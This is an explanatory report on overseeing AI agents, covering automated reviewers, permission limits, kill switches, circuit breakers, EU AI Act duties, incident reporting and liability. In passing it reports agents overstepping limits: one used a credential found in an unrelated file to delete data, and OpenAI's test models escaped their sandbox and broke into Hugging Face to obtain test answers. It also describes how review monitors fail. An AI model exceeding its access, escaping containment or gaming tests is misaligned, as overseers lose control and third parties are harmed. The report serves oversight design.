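An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, since even models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. For example, if the agent wrongly classifies a folder as temporary because of its name, the reviewer may do the same.

Anthropic hides an agent's explanations from the reviewer so that they can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also hides the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of files it has read. When the reviewer saw both, it was worse at recognising actions that users hadn't authorised.

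Caper gives its reviewer evidence that the agent did not have when it proposed the command. If a folder's name has misled both models, a report that the command deletes the project's source code can correct the reviewer. But the reviewer must still be good enough to recognize harm from the report. Wu and colleagues found that a weaker reviewer blocked 5% of harmless commands when it had the report, instead of 54%, but didn't prevent more harm.

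People are not necessarily good at catching what a software reviewer misses. In Anthropic's comparison, the reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only six of those 116. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some commands are hard for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

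Fixed limits are the better backup because they don't depend on recognising a mistake. A $5,000 limit stops a $145,000 payment even if the agent and the reviewer both overlook the decimal point. But these limits miss whatever the people who wrote them overlooked. The rule that let Claude Code edit project files without review was reasonable for most files, but it also allowed edits that changed how a live system worked.

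### What tight limits cost

A company that has to approve every useful action might as well do the work itself. In the main test by Wu and colleagues, checks reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 57% to 49% with Caper and 44% with Claude Code's reviewer. Under Caper, the share of tasks that the agent declined or paused before doing any harm rose from 9% to 19%. Caper prevented harm in 13% of tasks, but the agent also completed about 9% fewer tasks safely. In the test with hidden dangers, however, Caper raised the share of dangerous tasks that the agent completed safely from 18% to 61%, because it blocked the harmful command and gave the agent the reason.

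Software checks also have drawbacks. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although most of this is reusable. Their policy check delays every action, and if it breaks down, it blocks every action by all the agents that depend on it. They recommend simpler safeguards inside the agent's own program when the agent can take only a few known actions, works within one organisation, and nobody will ever have to prove to outsiders what it did.

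People also tend to turn off limits they find too annoying. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either done this or told the program to stop asking about commands. A looser limit can therefore protect more than a strict one that users turn off.

Companies can avoid much of the drawbacks of strict limits by applying them only to the few actions that they cannot reverse. In interviews with Anthropic, some of its customers described similar arrangements. The self-driving company Nuro blocks commands that delete whole folders and leaves most other decisions to the reviewer. At the payroll company Gusto, the engineer Chad Kunsman uses the reviewer for routine work but checks every action himself when an agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers, so their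 satisfaction proves little, but their arrangements show that a company can give agents different levels of autonomy for different tasks.

### Infrastructure outside any one company

The shop can enforce rules on its own agents but not on its suppliers'. If a supplier's agent sends it an order or a request for payment, the shop may not know who is responsible for that agent or what it is allowed to do. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose addressing such problems with shared systems outside the agents that would shape how they deal with people, companies and other agents.

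They compare training a model to behave well to teaching someone to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Road safety requires both, because even good drivers make mistakes and share the road with strangers.

The infrastructure would have three functions. The first is attribution, which links an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An agent could also carry an ID with certificates, such as one showing which tools it can use. The second is shaping interactions. A booking website could give agents a separate channel. If a fault began spreading among them, the website could close that channel while human customers kept booking. The third is response, which includes ways to report incidents and reverse an agent's actions.

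Chan and colleagues note that software for intervening in an agent's work, or undoing it, helps a company straight away, even if few others adopt it. But an ID is useful only if other companies recognise it, so the tools for dealing with outside parties are the hardest to introduce.

Companies have started to build such systems for payments. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, points out that today's payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout. They offer little support for delegating authority to software or proving what the user wanted. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides digital records, called mandates, of what the user has authorised. Linked mandates cover the purchase and the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. If the shop's agent ordered 500 coffee machines instead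 of 50, the mandates would help establish whether the shop had authorised the larger order.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The new version of the protocol lets agents buy things with no person present, on instructions given in advance, according to the FIDO Alliance. Competitors are working on the standards together. Mastercard and Visa lead the working group on payments, and Google and OpenAI help lead another on how agents prove who they act for.

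Public standards are at an earlier stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's draft on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses. The draft proposes a project that would start with agents inside a company and leave unknown agents from outside for later, so it would not yet help the shop with its suppliers' agents.

Chan and colleagues discuss several ways shared infrastructure could go wrong. Linking agents to people could expose private information. Certificates can also mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. Large companies may also prefer IDs that work only with their own products, to keep competitors out.

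A poor standard can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The internet's system for directing traffic between networks lets any network announce a route without proving that it has one. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the system, partly because each gains little until many others have switched.

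## Stopping agents automatically and by hand

Limits and checks let some errors through, so a company also needs a way to stop an agent that is already doing harm. Shutting down the agent may not be enough, because it starts work in other programs and at other companies, and much of that work can carry on after the agent has stopped.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

Suppose one of the online shop's agents writes an email with the wrong discount code and hands it to an outside mailing service, which starts sending it to 20,000 customers at 200 a minute. When an employee notices ten minutes later, 2,000 emails have gone out and the other 18,000 are waiting on the mailing service's computers.

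The person overseeing an agent can pause it, so that the harness makes no new tool calls but keeps the agent's context and can resume later. She can end its process, which shuts down the program running the agent and loses anything unsaved. She can withdraw its credentials, so that other systems refuse its requests. She can also halt a whole class of agents, such as all those sharing a model or instructions.

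None of this stops the 18,000 emails, because the mailing service has already accepted the job. She has to cancel it there. If she has just withdrawn the shop's only login for that service, she must first get a new one.

| Stop | What it prevents | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Its next tool calls | Scripts it has started, queued jobs, other agents |
| End its process | Its next tool calls, and any simple way to resume | The same, and some systems restart a stopped agent automatically |
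| Withdraw its credentials | New requests from the agent and its scripts | Jobs that other systems have accepted, and access through credentials nobody knew it had |
| Halt a class of agents | New actions by every agent in the class | Jobs already accepted elsewhere, and other agents that rely on the faulty output |

A pause that only held back new tool calls would not have stopped the script that deleted 48,218 files. Withdrawing credentials can cut off such a script, but only if staff know which credentials the agent has. PocketOS's agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

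Stopping a whole class of agents at once suits failures with a common cause. If all 50 email agents have the wrong returns deadline in their instructions, stopping them one at a time wastes minutes. But stopping the whole class also stops agents that are doing useful work.

Some products do not document any way to stop their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 products, lists no documented stop option for Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx or the automations people build with n8n, although all of them can act without supervision. On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A product may have a stop button that its documentation leaves out, but an employee would have trouble finding it in an emergency.

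### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the best-documented record of automatic stops. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell until they were down about 9% for the day, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures trading, investigated the fall and published their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

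The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 pm a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a poor guide to how fast to sell, because high-speed traders were buying contracts and quickly selling them on to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

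By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the official report, as quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

An automatic function at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place new orders. CME Group testified that the market had come close to failing. Sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had grown from 0.25 points to 6.5. After the pause, the price rose by more than 40 points.

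The function was designed to act before a chain reaction of sales began. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. IFM, a financial training institute, explains that the function pauses the market when these orders would push the price outside a permitted range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades.

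Nobody could have diagnosed the problem during the five-second pause, but pausing trading did not require a diagnosis. The pause did not stop the fund manager's program, which kept selling into a rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause seems to have worked by letting buyers return. One event cannot prove this, since prices might have turned anyway, but the E-mini reached its low for the day at the moment of the pause.

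The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares kept trading elsewhere, and as buyers withdrew, some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The country already had market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the October 1987 crash, but they triggered only if the market fell at least 10%.

### New rules and the rush before a halt

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Price bands later replaced this rule. Exchanges now refuse trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The bands block an absurd trade without interrupting reasonable ones.

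Regulators also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, stops for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and ends for the day if it falls 20%. Some stock index futures have limits at the same three levels, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020).

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers' software to reject orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes before they reach an exchange. The SEC later penalised Knight Capital for breaking this rule.

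A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news caused the next fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee said exchanges should examine their pre-trade safeguards, but it did not call for a longer pause. Programs can send new orders within five seconds, but people need minutes to absorb news and decide what to do.

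A trading halt prevents investors who need cash from selling, and it can worsen the fall it is supposed to stop. If traders expect trading to stop at a 7% fall, those who want to sell have a reason to hurry when the fall reaches 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can lower prices, increase volatility and make the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers the halt.

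The standard example of automatic halts worsening a fall comes from China. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rule was not the only cause, but the thresholds were close enough together to encourage traders to sell before the second one ended trading.

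Circuit breakers worked better in the United States. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examined the four trading halts of March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the pandemic. The group, made up of exchanges and industry advisers, concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm.

The magnet effect depends on participants who know the threshold and lose something if a halt stops them before they finish. The shop's email agents have no reason to hurry before a pause. Agents that buy scarce goods for rival companies might hurry if their instructions reward them for finishing first.

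### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a trading firm runs 200 agents, and a shared fault makes each of them lose $5 a second, or $1,000 a second in total. If software stops them after ten seconds, the firm loses $10,000. If a person needs ten minutes to notice the fault, understand it and stop the agents, the firm loses $600,000.

The software needs a threshold for stopping the agents. For example, it could add up their gains and losses over every ten seconds and stop them all if the total loss exceeds a set amount. A fault in all 200 agents causes a loss of $10,000, which is easy to recognise. A fault in only 70 causes a loss of $3,500, which a lower threshold will usually catch sooner.

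But healthy agents also have bad moments. Suppose their normal results over ten seconds average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. A trading day of six and a half hours has 2,340 ten-second periods, and each one is a chance for a false stop. If every false stop costs $2,000 in missed business, the thresholds compare like this:

| Threshold | False stops | Yearly cost of false stops | Average loss from a fault in 70 agents |
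|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | One in six years | About $340 | $52,000 |
| $4,000 | 19 a year | $37,000 | $11,000 |
| $3,000 | About 800 a year | $1.6 million | $5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $4,000 saves about $41,000 per fault, so it pays for itself if such a fault happens once a year. Lowering it again to $3,000 saves only about $6,000 more per fault and adds over $1.5 million a year in costs from false stops. The firm would need about 250 such faults a year to justify the second reduction, and staff would probably switch the trigger off long before that many occurred.

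Real losses tend to include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so false stops would be more common than this and would cluster on turbulent days, when stopping may cost the most. The trigger, like the running totals that catch repeated payments, works only for harm that a program can count. Even a perfect trigger would not prevent the first $10,000 of losses, which only a limit such as a spending cap could reduce.

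### When stopping makes things worse

A stop does no damage if the system can safely remain as it is for a while. Engineers call this a safe state. The shop's email agents are nearly always in one, because customers can wait an hour for a reply.

Other tasks are unsafe to stop partway through. If an agent is moving 500 coffee machines between warehouses and stops after removing them from one stock list but before adding them to the other, the website will show them as sold out. A trading agent might buy $10 million of shares and then sell futures of equal value to protect against a fall in the market. If a circuit breaker stops it between the two steps, the firm owns $10 million of unprotected shares. A 3% fall would then cost $300,000, so the $2,000 estimate for a false stop may be too low.

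Designers can reduce this problem by marking the points where an agent's work is complete enough to leave. An ordinary pause would wait for the next such point, and an emergency stop would take effect at once. To choose between them, staff would have to judge whether another minute of the error would do more harm than half-finished work.

Some services can never be stopped safely, such as processing payments or monitoring hospital patients' vital signs. Banks, technology companies and researchers discussed this problem in February 2026 at a forum run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system. Others suggested that firms set circuit breakers in advance for their riskiest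 uses of AI. The minutes record members' opinions, not Bank policy.

These services have to switch to something simpler when their agents are stopped. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, interviewed in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, describes a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. The shop could freeze its prices at the last ones somebody checked. A bank could let a fixed program handle regular payments and hold unusual ones. Companies have to build these fallbacks beforehand, maintain them, and have people who still know how to run them.

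### Agents that belong to many firms

In the examples so far, one company controls all the agents. In a market, the agents may belong to hundreds of firms, and no firm can stop another firm's agents.

The Bank of England has discussed this problem several times in 2026. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents might "respond similarly" to the same triggers and amplify volatility when markets are under stress. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. If 100 agents each sell a falling share, each sale may be sensible, but together they make the price fall further.

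The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI. Breeden said that for now trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

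Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, raised a different concern in an article on 30 September. He wrote that the most advanced AI models increasingly help to improve themselves, and warned that without effective means of intervention a model "progressively governs itself". According to Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, Bailey wanted to start with rigorous tests, before and after deployment, to make sure that intervention is possible and works. Formal regulation might come later. Popowicz (2026) calls this a "kill switch" in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, but the proposal Ingham describes is to test whether people can intervene, and it doesn't specify how they would.

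In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, called for access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of AI, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). It announced no trading halt for AI. By early December the position was this:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for trading by AI | A question for research |
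| Tests of whether people can intervene in advanced models | Bailey's recommendation |
| Access controls and monitoring for agents | The committee's recommendation |
| New expectations on cyber resilience | Under consultation since 19 November |
| A way for each firm to cancel all its trading programs' open orders at once | Required since 2018 |

The last rule predates current AI agents. It is a real kill switch, but it cancels only one firm's unfilled orders and does not reverse completed trades.

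The risk Breeden described is probably still small. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the financial firms that completed the full version used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some members of the February forum asked whether AI adds anything new to the risks of ordinary trading programs. Others replied that AI is less predictable and operates on a larger scale.

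When no single firm can stop everyone's agents, a shared service may be able to. The exchange did this in 2010. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that card networks and payment companies could withdraw an agent's access to money, as they already block transactions under sanctions law. This would stop only some kinds of harm, since an agent can delete files without using a payment network.

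A company that runs a popular model on its own computers could likewise refuse requests from every agent that uses it. This would not affect models that anyone can download and run. It would also create a common-cause failure by stopping properly working agents at thousands of firms in the same second, including some agents with no safe state.

### Can a kill switch contain an incident?

Sceptics argue that kill switches will not contain serious incidents, because a copy of the agent may be running somewhere its owner does not know about and cutting the power may be slow. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials would first have to find the computers, and if the firms refused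 to act, they would probably need a court order. Even after the electricity was cut, the data centre might keep running on backup power, as happened in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection.

Someone also has to decide to use the switch, possibly before the facts are clear. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers who want kill switches have not settled who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because shutting down costs them money and helps their competitors.

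Vermeer also gives the best reply, which is that stopping AI worldwide would be almost impossible, but cutting off the systems at one site could be enough for the incidents seen so far. "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall. Most companies that use agents face this easier problem, because the harm comes from agents they started, acting through accounts they control. Colgan and colleagues write about a much rarer emergency in which the operator has lost control or will not act.

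Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests a design in which each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The system would then stop if the authorities hesitated, whereas with an ordinary switch it would keep running. But a broken connection would also stop every healthy system. A minute is also a long time for fast agents, and the 200 trading agents would lose $60,000 in that time.

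Sceptics rightly point out that an off switch does nothing until somebody notices the problem, and the Hugging Face break-in ran for days. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo harm it has already done. Companies therefore have reason to combine the switch with alarms and ways to undo mistakes, but they still need the switch to stop an error once they notice it.

A switch can also fail when someone uses it. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, therefore asks for a stop that people have already used or tested. The online shop could halt all 50 email agents on a quiet Sunday morning, count the emails that still go out, and time how long it takes to find the person with the login for the mailing service.

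## Who must answer for oversight: law, regulators and organisations

Rehearsing an emergency stop takes the online shop a Sunday morning and brings in no revenue. Some companies will skip such work unless someone holds them responsible for what their agents do. Laws, courts, insurers and contracts can all do this, but they help against fast errors only if they change what a company does beforehand, because no judge or regulator can step in during the 103 seconds it takes an agent to delete 48,218 files.

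### A person, a capability or a result

An oversight rule can require a company to have a person present, maintain a capability, or achieve a result. For the shop's payment agent, a rule about presence might require an employee to approve every payment. A rule about capability might require that staff be able to stop the agent within a minute. A rule about results might forbid the shop from paying any invoice twice but let it choose how to prevent this.

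An inspector can easily check a rule about presence by looking for a name in a log. But the shop could comply by having someone click "approve" all day, which protects nobody if she misses most of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did. A rule about capability allows faster protection because software can stop the agent, but an untested stop button also satisfies the rule on paper. A rule about results covers every cause of a double payment, including causes nobody foresaw, though a regulator usually finds out about a breach after the money has gone.

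### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. The companies that develop these systems, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Gardhouse and colleagues set out, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output and halt the system "in a safe state".

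These are all capabilities. Article 14 requires human presence only for software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This can work for a system that produces a few serious matches a day, but would not work for 50 agents that make 100 requests a minute.

The Act requires less of deployers, the companies that use a system someone else has developed. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find that although a provider must design oversight measures and tell deployers how to use them, the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement them. Suppose the shop buys a recruitment agent with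 a screen for reviewing rejected applicants. The shop must name a trained person to oversee the agent, but it is less clear that it must set up the screen.

Many agents fall outside Article 14. The shop's customer-record agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk, although it can destroy the company's data. Providers usually classify their own products and need no regulator's approval before selling them. Classification is often hard. In a study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

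Article 14 does not apply yet. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Do override and rollback suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes a kind of control that is hard to exercise over an agent. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers have foreseen the events that should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may fail in a way nobody listed. Reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. A person can override an agent in real time only if they understand what it is doing as it acts. The agent's provider also needs detailed information about the underlying model, and the Act doesn't oblige the model's developer to disclose enough of it. Finally, close oversight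 is expensive and can remove the agent's main advantage, its ability to work on its own.

The best reply is that some designs ought to fail Article 14's requirements. If the shop's recruitment agent emails rejections as soon as it decides on them, nobody can override them. The provider can fix this by holding each rejection for a day, or by not giving the agent access to email. On this view, the duty to make outputs reversible leads providers to build the delays, drafts and narrow permissions that agents need anyway, without requiring anyone to react at an agent's speed. The Act also allows a procedure similar to a stop button, which could include a circuit breaker. Like the five-second pause in the flash crash, a circuit breaker can work even if nobody predicted the particular fault.

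This reply is convincing for actions the provider controls, but weaker when a deployer connects an agent to new tools after buying it, because the provider may never have considered whether those tools' effects can be reversed. It also depends on how regulators interpret a few general phrases. The European standards bodies have been working on technical standards that should make the duties more precise, and delays in that work were a main reason for postponing the rules. Even on the generous reading, the duty is to make a stop possible, and a company could meet much of it without having anyone on duty to use the stop.

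### Voluntary frameworks and one strict rule

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework written specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, to choose checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as one that cannot be undone, and to check regularly whether that human oversight still works. The framework comes closer than Article 14 of the EU AI Act to addressing reviewer fatigue.

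American standards work is voluntary too. NIST's draft on agent identity concerns the ability to tell which agent acted and on whose behalf. The agency also published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems. Such standards can gain force later if customers write them into contracts or courts use them to judge whether a company was careful.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the strictest duties in California's and New York's state laws depend on the size of the developer, while the EU's depend on what the system is for. Using developer size avoids arguments about whether an agent counts as high-risk, but it leaves out small companies whose agents may be just as capable.

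The rule closest to requiring a result comes from the stock market, and regulators wrote it before today's agents existed:

| Rule | What it asks for | Type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duties | People can understand, override and halt the system | Capability | Applies from December 2027 |
| Article 14, remote identification | Two people confirm each match | Presence | Applies from December 2027 |
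| Article 26 | The deployer assigns a competent overseer | Presence | Applies from December 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools, and approval at checkpoints | Capability and presence | Voluntary |
| NIST's draft on agent identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom | Capability | Voluntary, in draft |
| SEC rule for brokers | Software rejects orders above preset limits | Close to a result | In force |

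The SEC could write such a rule because a program can compare an order's price and size with a limit. A regulator could do the same for agents that make payments or delete records. But an agent that screens job applicants needs to make fair decisions, and no program can measure fairness as easily as price or size.

### Reports that arrive days later

Several laws also require companies to report serious failures. The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Lawmakers have postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems. A separate code of practice already applies to developers of the most advanced models who have signed it. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

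California's law on advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to notify the governor's emergency office. The law shortens this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

In fifteen days, an agent could repeat the 103-second deletion more than 12,000 times. A shorter deadline would not help much, because it would still run from when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI has said that it learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, which had already stopped it by then, so even a one-hour deadline would have produced a report only after the attack was over.

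A report can still protect other people. If an agent fails because of a flaw in a widely used model, a warning on the second day may reach thousands of companies that have not yet had the same problem. Reports also help with slow failures. If the drinks manufacturer had reported its surplus of cans after two weeks, another factory with the same software could have checked its own count. A reporting deadline also makes a company collect evidence while its logs still exist, which later helps settle who pays.

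For agents, these benefits depend on details the laws handle poorly. Under the AI Act, the duty to report arises once somebody can establish a causal link between the system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is difficult to establish when a model, a tool and a deployer's settings all contributed. Providers of high-risk systems must investigate an incident, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to report what they found, so other companies may learn that something failed without learning why.

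SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Reports under SB 53 also go to the state rather than to the public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models escaped from their test environments, but KQED notes that other developers' silence doesn't show that their models have stayed contained.

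Reid and colleagues find that existing incident databases mostly contain dramatic failures that were already public. Companies would learn more from the small, odd failures that others discover internally, but those who discover them have little reason to publish them.

### Builder, deployer and user

When an agent does harm, several companies and people have usually contributed. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, in which nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The deletion of PocketOS's database is an example. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, Crane created the token, and Railway's system carried out the deletion. Any of the four could have prevented the loss, and each could reasonably blame the other three.

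The AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. A company like Railway, which runs a service that an agent uses as a tool, may be none of these. For such companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts with the system's provider. In this case, though, the easiest fix was for Railway to add a 48-hour delay to its service.

If nobody assigns responsibility in advance, it tends to fall on the person nearest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

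The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit Herzberg while she was pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and the car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

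Vasquez was partly to blame. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. Elish's idea applies even to an operator who is partly at fault, if her share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control.

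An employee who approves an agent's requests is in a similar position, because the log will show her name beside the bad payment. The four conditions for effective oversight that Passi and Singh describe can also be used to judge whether blaming her is fair. If she did not know what the agent could do, could not see what it had done, or lacked the power or time to stop it, the fault lies largely with whoever designed her job. If all four conditions were met and she approved the request without reading it, she bears a good part of the blame.

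### Liability and insurance

Like a rule about results, liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes and lets it decide how to avoid that harm, so a company can benefit from an enforced limit that no regulator has thought of. The AI Act doesn't give people harmed by AI a right to sue, but other EU law can. New EU rules on product liability cover products sold after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

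These rules cover private individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, so the shop could not use them to recover the cost of 11,400 deleted customer records. It would have to rely on its contract with the agent's provider, which may well limit what the provider owes. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused harm through AI.

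Ordinary damages may also be too low to deter companies from taking large risks. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. Suppose a careless test does $1 million of damage but had a 1% chance of doing $1 billion. The average harm from such tests is about $11 million, but a company usually pays only $1 million, and after a $1 billion disaster it may go bankrupt before paying in full. Adding $10 million in punitive damages to the ordinary case would bring the payment up to about the average harm. Setting that amount would be difficult, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen.

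Insurers could cover such risks for a yearly premium. Lower premiums for agents with spending caps, tested stops and reliable logs would give companies a reason to add these safeguards before anything goes wrong. A company that insures AI agents has already developed a standard for this purpose, AIUC-1, which Reid and colleagues cite for practices such as logging.

Common-cause failures make agents difficult to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million a year and can plan for it. If every shop uses the same model and all the risk comes from one shared flaw, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in one year out of 100. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary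 business policies. If many insurers exclude AI, the companies with the most to lose may be unable to buy cover.

### Who answers for a test environment?

The July break-in at Hugging Face is now the main test case for these questions. It is simpler than most agent failures because one company built the models, ran the agents and designed the environment that was supposed to contain them. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. The environment's only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might store the answers to their test.

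California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how many were serious.

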